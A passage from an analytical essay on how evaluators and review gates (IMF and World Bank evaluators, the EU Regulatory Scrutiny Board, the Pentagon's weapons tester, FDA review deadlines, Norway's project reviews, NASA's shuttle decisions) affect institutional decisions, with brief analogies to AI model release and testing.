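Under the rules, a country must meet four criteria. It must be under exceptional pressure in its payments abroad, its public debt must be sustainable with high probability, it must have good prospects of borrowing from private lenders again, and its economic programme must have a reasonable chance of success.

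Greece did not clearly meet the debt criterion in 2010. The IMF could have required Greece's creditors to accept lower or later payments before it lent, but European governments feared this would spread panic to other countries and their banks. The Board instead approved a loan of €30 billion and created an exemption for cases with a high risk of such spillovers. The IMF used the exemption again for Ireland and Portugal.

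Greece restructured its debt in 2012 anyway. In their 2013 review, IMF staff acknowledged that the programme had failed to restore market confidence and that the recession had been far deeper than they had forecast. They noted that the delay had let private creditors escape while public lenders took on the debt. But they argued that the loan had bought time for the rest of the euro area to build its defences, so the review was at most a qualified admission that the exemption had been a mistake.

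Staff proposed removing the exemption in 2014, the United States Congress also pressed for its removal when it approved an increase in the IMF's resources in December 2015, and the Board agreed in January 2016. The IMF's own staff therefore contributed to the rule change by looking back, but the independent office did not publish its report until six months after the change. The office was presumably already at work by January, and staff may have wanted to act before it reported, but this is a guess.

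The office's report also covered how the IMF had made the exemption, which the staff review had largely left out. The Board had approved a general change to its lending policy as part of the decision on Greece, without the careful review such a change normally receives. The office recommended stronger procedures to prevent this. It also asked for clearer guidance on lending to members of a currency union, which the IMF adopted in 2018. The guidance is a better example of the office's influence because it followed the recommendation.

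The office also reported that it could not find written records on some sensitive matters, so it could not always tell who had made a decision. An evaluator who reviews a decision years later depends on what people chose to write down at the time.

After removing the exemption, the IMF still had to decide how strictly to apply the remaining rules. The 2016 reform also gave it more flexibility to lend when a country's debt was sustainable but not with high probability. In 2018 staff put Argentina in this category, and the IMF approved the largest loan in its history. Argentina restructured its debt two years later. The office did not report on the policy as a whole until 2024.

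The World Bank has had similar trouble applying what it already knew. Before Arun III, it had financed another Nepali dam, Marsyangdi, and let builders finish it well before anyone carried out the resettlement plan. The Bank had decided not to finance new projects involving resettlement for agencies that were breaking earlier promises on it. Bradlow finds no sign that staff considered this with Arun III. The Panel noted that the Bank's evaluators had repeatedly called for better supervision of resettlement, yet IDA's monitoring remained chronically inadequate.

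The China case led to a more visible change, when Wolfensohn strengthened the Bank's environment department. The Panel's history calls this the first major restructuring to result from one of its investigations. A stronger department could affect every later project, including those nobody complained about.

### Expecting to be judged

Staff may also take more care because they know someone will examine their work. This effect could matter more than any single report, since an evaluator studies only some decisions but could influence all of them. It is very hard to measure, because a bad loan that nobody proposes usually leaves no trace.

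According to the Panel's history, the Panel's "mere existence" helped to change the Bank's culture. This is weak evidence, because the Panel commissioned the book for its anniversary and the book draws on interviews with people who had worked with or followed the Panel. The plans that managers rushed to the Board are better evidence, because they show a change in behaviour. But managers wrote them after someone had complained, and perhaps mainly to avoid an investigation.

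There is also evidence that expecting an evaluation changes little. The World Bank had long had an evaluation office by 1992, when an internal task force found an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible. IMF staff know that every exceptionally large loan will be reviewed after it ends, yet the IMF's evaluation office found that these loans came with much the same policies as ordinary ones. Neither case shows what would have happened without evaluators, which might have been worse.

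The strongest evidence comes from an experiment reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads under a programme backed by the World Bank. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken arranged for a randomly chosen group of villages to be told that an audit was certain. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with what the village had reported spending. The share of money missing was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

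This shows that expecting a check can change what people do while they can still choose. But the villagers knew that the auditors would come soon and would look for missing money, which is fairly easy to define. An IMF economist who makes an optimistic debt forecast has much less to fear. The evaluation office may never study that loan, and if it does, it may report years later and conclude that the forecast was reasonable.

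Fear of criticism can also lead an organisation to avoid difficult work. Nepali Times wrote that the World Bank was "badly burnt" by Arun III and stayed away from hydropower for years. However, a former head of Nepal's electricity authority, quoted by Poudel, points out that the Bank approved a 1,450-megawatt hydroelectric project in Pakistan only three months after it abandoned Arun III. If the Bank did become more cautious, it seems to have done so mainly in Nepal.

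## How does a review that must come before commitment work?

The World Bank's Inspection Panel could influence Arun III and the China project only because the Bank's directors chose to wait for it. A pre-commitment review gate requires decision-makers to wait. The European Commission has such a gate for new laws, the Green Climate Fund for grants and loans, and the Pentagon for weapons. In all three, someone with more authority than the reviewers can still go ahead.

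### The Commission's scrutiny board

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has in principle the sole right to propose EU laws. Before it makes a major proposal, its staff write an impact assessment, which defines the problem, compares possible solutions and estimates their costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the draft.

The board has nine members: a chair with the rank of director-general, four other senior Commission officials and four outside experts. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, the members work for the board full-time and have no other policy responsibilities. Their three-year terms cannot be renewed, but the Commission can extend them by up to one year in exceptional circumstances.

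Under the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's rules of procedure (2023), a department must propose a review date at least three months ahead and send the complete draft at least four weeks before the meeting, which is private. The board sends its preliminary remarks at least two working days before the meeting and must deliver its opinion within three working days after it. A department therefore normally waits about a month for the opinion after sending the draft.

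The board judges the quality of the assessment against the Commission's own guidelines. It does not judge whether the law is a good idea, so a careful assessment of an unwise law could pass.

The verdict can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. The Commission needs one of the first two before it can adopt a proposal that comes with an impact assessment. After a negative verdict, the department must revise the draft and submit it again. An assessment of the EU's disclosure rules for investment products, for example, passed with reservations at its second review.

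If the second opinion is also negative, only the vice-president for interinstitutional relations and foresight may put the proposal to the commissioners, who then decide whether to go ahead. The review therefore binds the department that wrote the proposal but not the Commission's political leaders, who can override it but must take responsibility for doing so, having seen the board's objections.

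The board also reviews evaluations of existing laws, but the department can publish an evaluation despite a negative opinion. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* counts 50 impact assessments and 8 evaluations, with more negative opinions on evaluations than the year before. Most of the board's work in 2023 was therefore on impact assessments, which it could at least delay.

### How independent is the board?

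Board members may not take instructions from anyone or discuss a particular case with outside groups that have a direct stake in it. They may meet a department while it is still planning an assessment, but they speak only for themselves, and their advice does not bind the board. This limits but does not remove the self-review threat, which is the risk that members will judge work they advised on.

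The board is part of the Commission, whose work it reviews. The Commission appoints all nine members, and the chair needs the agreement of the Commission's president to change the rules of procedure. The Commission's Secretariat-General supplies the staff who draft the opinions, although they answer only to the board for this work. The Secretariat-General also supports the board's dealings with other departments, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The four internal members may also hope for another post at the Commission when their terms end, unlike the head of the IMF's evaluation office, who cannot expect one at the IMF.

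The commissioners see the board's opinion before they decide, but the public sees it only after the Commission has adopted the proposal. If the Commission drops a proposal because of a negative opinion, the public may never learn why. The board publishes a list of the drafts it has considered, so an outsider could notice that a proposal had disappeared but could not tell whether the board was responsible. This makes it difficult to count the proposals dropped because of the board's review, which are the cases where the review had its greatest effect.

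### An override: the corporate due diligence law

In 2021 Commission staff were preparing a due diligence law, which would require companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains. The department submitted its impact assessment on 9 April, and the board rejected the assessment in May.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave its reasons in the two opinions in *Impact assessment / Sustainable Corporate Governance* (2021). In the first, it found that the draft described the problem vaguely, offered too few options and did not show that the benefits would justify the costs, although the measures could apply to up to two million companies. It also asked what evidence there was that small companies had enough market power to change their suppliers' behaviour.

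The department took six months to revise the assessment. On 26 November the board acknowledged that the revision was significant but gave a second negative opinion, partly for the same reasons. Two of its more specific objections were:

- The draft had ruled out every form of mandatory due diligence that did not make companies liable for damages in court, without evidence that the alternatives would fail.
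- European companies might abandon suppliers with poor records, and foreign competitors might then take those suppliers over. The Europeans would lose business and conditions would not improve.

The board told the department to seek political guidance on whether the proposal could go ahead and on what conditions. The Commission adopted the proposal three months later, on 23 February 2022.

The European Commission published the proposal together with both opinions and its reply, *Follow-up to the second opinion of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2022). In the reply, it offered more evidence but acknowledged that it had not revised the impact assessment in substance. Instead, it had changed the proposal by removing all small and medium-sized companies from its scope, shortening the list of high-risk industries, and dropping several duties for directors as well as mandatory science-based climate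 targets, but it kept liability in court.

| | Less extensive option in the impact assessment | Adopted proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Very large companies | 9,400 | 9,400 |
| Smaller companies in high-risk industries | about 34,600 | about 2,300 |
| Total facing new compliance costs | 44,000 | 11,700 |

These Commission estimates for EU companies show a fall of about 73%. The board had asked for better evidence that the law should cover medium-sized companies, and the Commission responded by excluding them.

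The European Commission says the board's opinions led to these changes. It had just overridden the board, so it had a reason to claim it had listened. But the board had questioned several of the features the Commission removed, which makes the claim more believable. Other commissioners or business groups may have wanted the same changes, so the board probably wasn't the only cause.

The review also caused a delay. More than ten months passed between the first submission and the Commission's decision, and the department spent six of them revising its draft. A department that expects such a delay has a reason to prepare a better assessment the first time, even if it believes the commissioners would eventually decide in its favor.

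### Avoiding the gate

In 2025 the Commission reopened the due diligence rules with a proposal called Omnibus I, which it presented as an urgent simplification. It prepared no impact assessment, so the board had nothing to give a verdict on. Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

Civil society groups complained about this proposal and about others on migrant smuggling and farming. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), the Commission justified the urgency by citing changing political priorities for Omnibus I, geopolitical developments for migration, and protests for farming. The Ombudsman objected that such a broad reading of urgency would let the Commission's leaders call almost anything urgent. In November 2025 she found that the procedural failings, taken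 together, amounted to maladministration.

The practice went beyond those three cases. RegWatchEurope, a network of national bodies that scrutinise regulation, studied the first six omnibus packages of 2025. Together, the packages covered more than 50 existing EU laws, and none came with an impact assessment.

The European Commission argued to the Ombudsman that its framework for preparing laws was "not legally binding", and that it had objective reasons to act urgently. On the legal point, the Ombudsman replied that an EU institution limits its own discretion when it publishes internal rules, and can't simply depart from them. If the Commission is right, a review required by such rules works only as long as the people it is meant to restrain are willing to follow them.

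In April 2026 the Commission announced changes in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). The board will review more proposals, but its power will depend on how the Commission classifies them:

- For a major proposal, it will still give a positive or negative opinion.
- For a "targeted" proposal, one that does not significantly alter the aims of an existing law, it will only recommend improvements.
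- For an urgent proposal with significant effects, the Commission will prepare an impact assessment where feasible, and the board will again only make recommendations.
- In the most urgent cases, the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive the usual steps. Staff must then publish a document explaining the problem, the chosen approach and its main effects no later than three months after the Commission adopts the proposal.

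The additional reviews may improve proposals that the board would not otherwise have seen, but they can't block anything. The block would apparently not apply to a major proposal either if the Commission treated it as urgent. The criteria for urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which seems broad enough to cover the cases the Ombudsman criticised. An article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the reform legitimises the Commission's growing practice of cutting impact assessments short.

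The complainants also pointed out that the commissioner who grants a waiver may be the one responsible for the proposal, and that the rules name nobody else to decide in that case. The Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026. She welcomed the Commission's generally constructive reply but found it still not clear enough about what the Commission would do. She said she would monitor the matter.

A document published three months late can still be useful, because the European Parliament and the national governments must approve a proposal before it becomes law. The Commission has already committed itself by then, but Parliament and the governments may not have. The complainants warned, however, that these bodies sometimes pass urgent laws within months.

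### The Green Climate Fund: a panel and an evaluation unit

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Its Board decides which projects to finance and has 24 members, half from developing countries and half from developed ones. Projects must go through a review before the Fund commits money, and the Fund also has an office that evaluates its work afterwards.

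The gate is the Independent Technical Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts whom the Board appoints. A bank, UN agency or other approved organisation submits a funding proposal, and the Fund's own staff review it. The panel then assesses it against six criteria:

1. its likely effect on emissions or resilience;
2. its potential to bring about wider change;
3. its other benefits for development;
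4. the needs of the country;
5. the country's commitment to the project;
6. its efficiency and effectiveness.

The panel can endorse a proposal, attach conditions or decline to endorse it. Its assessment goes with the proposal to the Board, which decides, and the Fund publishes the assessment among the Board's papers. Unlike the Commission's scrutiny board, the panel assesses the project's own merits, so its advice directly addresses whether the Fund should pay for it.

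The Independent Evaluation Unit looks back at the Fund's projects, policies and procedures. The Board appoints its head, who reports to the Board rather than to the Fund's managers. The unit has no vote on individual projects, but it can examine many of them together to assess whether the Fund's selection process, including the panel, works. An expert who reads one proposal at a time may not notice that dozens of others share the same weakness, or that projects with very positive assessments later struggle.

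The panel and the unit are separate, but both answer to the same Board, which approved the projects and may not welcome a finding that one was a mistake.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The United States Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge weapons the services were eager to buy. The president appoints the director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate must confirm the appointment. The president can dismiss the director.

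In operational testing, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. The manufacturer's staff may take part only in work they would also do in wartime. The armed services run the tests, but the director must first approve the test plans for major weapons. The director can therefore prevent a service from running a test that is too easy, which is a stronger power than any the office has over the production decision.

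The Pentagon usually buys a new weapon in small numbers first, which it calls low-rate production. Under the law in 2025, a major programme could not move to full-rate production until the director had reported to the defence secretary and the defence committees in Congress. The report had to state whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. "Suitable" covers matters such as reliability and maintenance.

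The law did not require the report to be favourable, so the Pentagon, unlike a company seeking approval for a drug, could order full production immediately after receiving a report that its product was unsuitable. The director has influence mainly because Congress, which controls the money, receives the same report. The office also publishes an annual report on the programmes it oversees, without the classified findings.

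Three cases show how differently the Pentagon can respond to criticism from this office.

In November 2000 the director found that the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, was not suitable for operations, mainly because it was unreliable and hard to maintain. The Navy was due to decide on full-rate production, but postponed the decision after an Osprey crashed in December, killing four Marines. It approved full-rate production only in 2005, after a redesign and new tests. Because of the crash, we cannot know whether the director's report alone would have led the Navy to postpone.

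In 2012 the office judged an Army intelligence system called DCGS-A ineffective, unsuitable and vulnerable to attack. The Pentagon still approved its deployment by the end of the year, but without the part for top-secret material. The due diligence law also went ahead in a narrower form after its reviewers criticised it.

The F-35 fighter reached full-rate production in March 2024, although the office had reported for years that the aircraft was less reliable and less often available than the services required. By then, the manufacturer had delivered about 1,000 of them, labeled as low-rate production. The Pentagon had obeyed the rule, but the practical commitment had come years earlier, when several countries were building their air forces around the aircraft. A developer could do the same with an AI model by calling a very wide release a "preview".

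In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors for support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress replied that the cuts would weaken the main independent check on new weapons.

The order did not change the legal requirement for a report, but the report's quality depends on the evaluators' work. With half the staff, the office would have to examine fewer programmes, examine each one less closely or take longer. Taking longer would hold up production, and managers could then blame the evaluators for the delay. Even when Congress requires a review by law, the defence secretary can weaken it by cutting the staff who carry it out.

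### The three gates compared

| | EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Green Climate Fund technical panel | Pentagon test director |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Before the Commission adopts a proposal; opinion within three working days of the meeting | Before the Fund's Board votes on a project | Before full-rate production, but often after years of low-rate production |
| **Binding force** | A negative opinion blocks the department; urgent and targeted proposals get recommendations only | Advice to the Board | The report must exist, but its findings do not bind |
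| **Override** | After two negative opinions, the commissioners can go ahead if one vice-president submits the proposal | The Board decides | Pentagon leaders can approve production despite an adverse report |
| **Publication** | After the Commission adopts the proposal | With the Board's papers | Report to Congress; public annual report without classified findings |
| **Protection of the reviewers** | Full-time, non-renewable three-year terms; the Commission appoints all members | Outside experts; the Board appoints them | Senate confirmation; the president can dismiss the director, and the defence secretary can cut staff |

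## How can one tell whether such reviews change decisions?

How often reviewers object is a poor measure of whether a review changes decisions, though it is the easiest one to use. Proposers repair or withdraw weak cases before the reviewers see them, and some objections are mistaken.

### Why refusals are a poor measure

In an example with invented numbers, an organisation receives 100 proposals, 10 of them unsafe. Its reviewers catch 80% of the unsafe proposals and wrongly object to 10% of the safe ones. They make 17 objections, 8 of them correct, and 2 unsafe proposals pass.

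Now suppose the proposers expect this scrutiny and fix 5 of the unsafe proposals in advance. The reviewers then receive 5 unsafe proposals and 95 safe ones. On average, they object to 4 of the unsafe proposals and 9.5 of the safe ones, so objections fall to 13.5 and only 1 unsafe proposal passes.

| Illustrative case | Unsafe proposals submitted | Expected objections | Correct objections | Unsafe proposals that pass |
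|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewers catch 80%, no repairs | 10 | 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Reviewers catch 80%, 5 repaired in advance | 5 | 13.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Reviewers catch 45%, no repairs | 10 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

With the repairs, the review keeps nine unsafe proposals from going ahead, but only four of them appear in the record as correct objections. The share of objections that are correct also falls from about 47% to about 30%, so the reviewers seem less accurate even though they work exactly as they did before. A manager who looked only at the objections might decide that the reviewers had become a nuisance when they were in fact doing the most good.

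The last row of the table shows much weaker reviewers, who catch only 45% of the unsafe proposals. They make 13.5 objections, as the good reviewers do after the repairs, but let through more than five times as many unsafe proposals, so counting objections would not distinguish the two groups. The share of negative opinions from the European Commission's scrutiny board is hard to interpret for the same reason, since departments may improve their drafts before submitting them.

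In drug development, most of the selection happens before the official review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites figures showing that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never reach approval, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about 60% of the applications it receives. Companies abandon many of these drugs because they don't work, and would do so without a regulator. They presumably abandon others because they expect the FDA to refuse them, but the figures don't separate the two groups.

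Mistaken objections are also hard to identify. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, injuries to patients will eventually reveal the error. If it refuses a good one, few patients ever take the drug, so its benefits stay unknown. When a proposer withdraws a good proposal for fear of a mistaken objection, there is even less evidence of what was lost.

Looking at what happened to the proposals is more informative. One can compare a draft with the version that went ahead, as the Commission's papers on the due diligence law allow. One can also study how decisions turned out, as researchers have done for large public projects in Norway and new drugs in the United States.

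### Norway's public projects

Norway requires outside advisers to examine large public projects before the government and parliament commit to them. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the scheme began in 2000, after a government committee reviewed 11 projects and recommended it. The original threshold was an estimated budget of 500 million Norwegian kroner.

Projects now go through two reviews, according to the university's Concept Research Programme. Before the Cabinet decides to start detailed planning, the advisers examine the choice of concept, such as whether a fjord needs a bridge, a tunnel or a better ferry. Before parliament approves the money, they examine the cost estimate and the plans for managing the project. The politicians make both decisions after the advisers report. The Ministry of Finance has a framework agreement with seven groups of advisers,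 so the advisers do not depend only on the ministry that wants the project.

Projects in the scheme have mostly kept to their budgets. In an early count, 80% finished at or below the cost limit parliament had approved. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) covers 96 projects, calls their cost performance reasonably good, and concludes that better estimates with outside review can significantly reduce overruns. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) compares the final cost of 111 projects with the budget in parliament's funding decision. It calls the results encouraging and better than most in the international literature.

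These are good results, but several things besides the review could explain them:

- **How parliament sets the budget.** Stochastic estimation gives a range of possible costs, with a probability for each. Norway normally sets the limit at a figure that has an 85% chance of being enough. If the estimates are right, about 15% of projects will exceed that limit and 85% will not. A reviewer who persuaded parliament to approve a larger sum would make overruns rarer without making any project cheaper.
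- **Growth before the budget.** A project's cost can double while officials are planning it. If parliament then approves the doubled figure and the builders keep to it, the project counts as a success.
- **Other changes.** The scheme arrived together with better methods of estimation, so it is hard to separate their effects. Norway also reorganised its roads agency, and Odeck (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates*, mentions an earlier paper on overruns after that change.
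- **The comparison.** The 1999 review covered only 11 projects, which is a thin basis for comparing costs before and after the scheme. Foreign projects differ in kind, and their governments may measure overruns from an earlier and lower estimate.

The Ministry of Finance, which runs the scheme, also funds the Concept Research Programme, the main group studying it. This makes independent studies more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the programme's figures. A stronger test would compare projects just above the review threshold with similar ones just below it, and check whether ministries had trimmed or split projects to avoid review.

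The Norwegian evidence suggests that parliament now has a fairly reliable cost estimate when it commits the money. It provides less evidence on whether parliament makes different choices as a result. According to *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects* (2019), Norway and Sweden both introduced such schemes because of low benefits relative to costs as well as frequent overruns. Better cost estimates would not show that the first problem had been solved, because a road that few people need can still finish on budget. To show an effect on choices, researchers would need to know which projects the government dropped or redesigned, and what it would have built without the advice.

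### American drug approvals

Unlike Norway's advisers, the FDA has a veto. The studies below compare approvals that came just before a deadline with approvals that came at other times, to test whether time pressure weakens the review. They have no comparison group of unreviewed drugs, so they can't show how much good the veto does.

Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, it agreed to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the others, shortened to ten in 1997. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed these targets.

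The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. Under the new law, this chance was about eight times as high for priority drugs in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the law. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, their peak moved too, which makes the peaks hard to attribute to anything but the deadlines.

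The effect on safety is much less certain. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes and published a revision, but maintained that his conclusion was right and that the FDA's own records contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

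According to revised figures in Fierce Healthcare, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The difference is large, but it rests on about 13 drugs with such problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so the dispute over the data matters a great deal. If five of those 13 had belonged in the second group, the rates would have been about 10% and 7%.

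The 2012 study returned to the question with 337 drugs and allowed for the disease, the year, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Among drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline:

- the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs;
- the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high;
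- safety alerts were also significantly more common;
- companies discontinued particular forms of the drug somewhat more often, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The estimate for withdrawals is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 1.5 to 32, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The range for black-box warnings is about 1.2 to 8.7.

Reviewers might also approve simple drugs early and leave difficult ones until the deadline, so that drugs approved just before it would cause more problems even if nobody had rushed. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, and these were presumably difficult too. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs with similar characteristics and still found the association, though they acknowledged that no such method can remove every hidden difference.

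Some evidence shows how rushing could do harm. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to consult outside advisers and about finishing drug labels in a hurry. A label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients should avoid the drug, so a mistake there can make a useful drug dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees on fewer drugs after the deadlines came in. It may have consulted them least on drugs approved just before a deadline, but only one of their two models showed a significant effect.

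FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli continued to disagree, arguing in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study left out obvious explanations and still contained clear errors. When they corrected the data and added other factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA staff then carried out a new study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, it covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received boxed warnings. Closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome. The researchers concluded that reviewers might not be able to foresee such problems from the data they currently receive.

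If they are right, giving reviewers more time with the same data would not help much. But with only 11 withdrawals, a study can easily miss a real effect. The FDA also has an interest in finding that its reviews are sound, and Carpenter had one in defending a conclusion he had already published.

A team outside the FDA found the link again in the same year. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports the team's results for 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a later safety event, and the rate was significantly higher among drugs approved near a deadline. The team counted FDA safety communications as well as warnings and withdrawals, for a total of 123 events. It also included biologics (medicines made from living cells), while the FDA's researchers studied only conventional small-molecule drugs. These differences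 may explain part of the disagreement. A link between deadlines and later safety problems seems more likely than not, but its size is unknown.

### Rushing without a formal deadline

Regulators also hurry when no official deadline requires it. Cohen and colleagues found that December accounted for 15% of American drug approvals and 21% of those in a group of other countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. Because these countries have different official time limits, the authors think that staff simply want to finish their work before a break.

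In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. Novelty did not explain the gap, and in the American data the gap remained after adjustment for how widely people used the drugs. It was also larger in years when December was especially busy, as one would expect if haste were the cause.

The study also checked whether companies might time their applications to get an easy December review. Drugs due for a decision in December, based on their application dates, had no more adverse effects than others. This makes deliberate timing unlikely, but it also raises a doubt about the main result. If many of these drugs were approved in December, and rushing made them less safe, some of the harm should have appeared in this group too.

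### What delay costs

A slower review may prevent harm, but it also delays a drug for people who would benefit from it. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines contributed to this drop, as did fees that paid for more reviewers. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, getting it to patients 14 months earlier would save nearly 1,200 people.

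Studies of drug safety count the injuries and warnings that follow approval, but they leave out patients who die waiting for a drug that is still under review, because nobody files a report on those deaths. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the review deadlines may have done more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues add that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty review could bring them closer to the right standard.

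They estimate that rushing causes about 1,400 deaths a year, or as many as 9,000 under other assumptions. To get the first figure, they multiplied the 77 drugs approved each December in the United States and the European Union by about 1,200 reported adverse effects per drug, took 20% of the total as the excess, and applied the 7.6% share of American reports that involved a death. These figures are rough, because a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the death.

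The lower estimate averages about 18 deaths per drug across the 77 drugs. Even if one more month of review would have prevented all of them, the delay would have caused more deaths than it prevented for any drug that saves more than 18 people a month. For a new headache pill, the extra month would almost certainly have been worthwhile. A single time limit for all drugs would therefore be a mistake, and the FDA's faster track for priority drugs makes sense even if it occasionally leads to errors.

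In the illustrative example, assuming nobody repairs a proposal in advance, the review is worth having only if the 8 unsafe proposals would do more harm than holding up 9 safe ones and making all 100 wait. A review that takes a day can be worth having even if few proposals are dangerous, but one that takes a year must prevent much more harm.

The FDA can also shorten the wait through accelerated approval, which is provisional and based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company keeps testing the drug after patients start to use it. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have received accelerated approval, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

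*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed all 52 new cancer drugs that received this provisional approval from 2011 to 2020. For their original use, 33 later gained full approval, 11 left the market and 8 still had provisional approval. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of the 52, mostly by adding warnings, and 2 left the market for safety reasons. These results show that much can remain unknown about a drug when it is provisionally approved, and that the FDA needs to be able to act on what it learns later. Because the study had no comparison group, it does not show that accelerated approval made the drugs more dangerous.

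### How a deadline can weaken a veto

The 1992 law did not change the FDA's power to refuse a drug. No law required the agency to meet the deadlines, and missing one did not mean automatic approval. A reviewer with doubts could also meet the deadline by refusing the drug, which often just returned the work to the company. It is therefore not obvious why deadlines should lead to hasty approvals rather than hasty refusals.

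Part of the answer is that the FDA faces different consequences for each choice. A missed deadline is immediately visible and may reduce the fees that pay the agency's staff. A refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. A bad approval may cause no visible trouble for years, and by then the public may not connect it with a rushed review. Cohen and colleagues point out that politicians and journalists also tend to judge drug regulators by the number of drugs they approve.

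A reviewer also needs time to find reasons for a refusal. If the FDA reaches its deadline before anyone has noticed a drug's problem, its veto is useless, and it may approve the drug in good faith. Outside testers who get only a few days with a new AI model face the same difficulty, whatever their formal powers.

People who push for faster decisions can come to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who helped speed up access to new drugs and later lamented that campaigners and regulators had let toxic drugs onto the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

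Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the rush. A regulator could cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could re-examine drugs approved just before a holiday after the holiday ends and before companies start selling them. The cap would delay some good drugs only because of the date. Re-examination would cause less delay, but different staff should carry it out so that nobody reviews their own decision.

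## What authority does an internal evaluator need?

NASA lost two space shuttles after engineers had raised concerns about the fault or damage that destroyed them. It reorganised its safety staff after each accident. In 2026 it published an inquiry into a third mission that could also have killed its crew. In all three cases, people inside NASA or its contractors had doubts that did not change a decision in time.

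### Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments joined with rubber seals. On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C). That was their temperature on the coldest previous launch, when hot gas had leaked past some of them. Forecasters expected a night well below freezing.

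The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA's booster managers attacked Thiokol's advice not to launch. One said that the advice appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Four managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections, and one of them signed and faxed a recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

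The NASA officials who made the final decision never learned that the engineers had objected, and nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. According to Time, the mission had already passed its Flight Readiness Review on 15 January, a meeting at which NASA polls its organisations on whether to go ahead.

For a few hours that evening, Thiokol had something close to a veto, because NASA's manager would not launch without its agreement. Its managers gave that up to please their largest customer. So a formal power to refuse is not enough if its holder depends on the people seeking approval.

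### Columbia and the separate technical authority

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up during reentry, and another seven people died.

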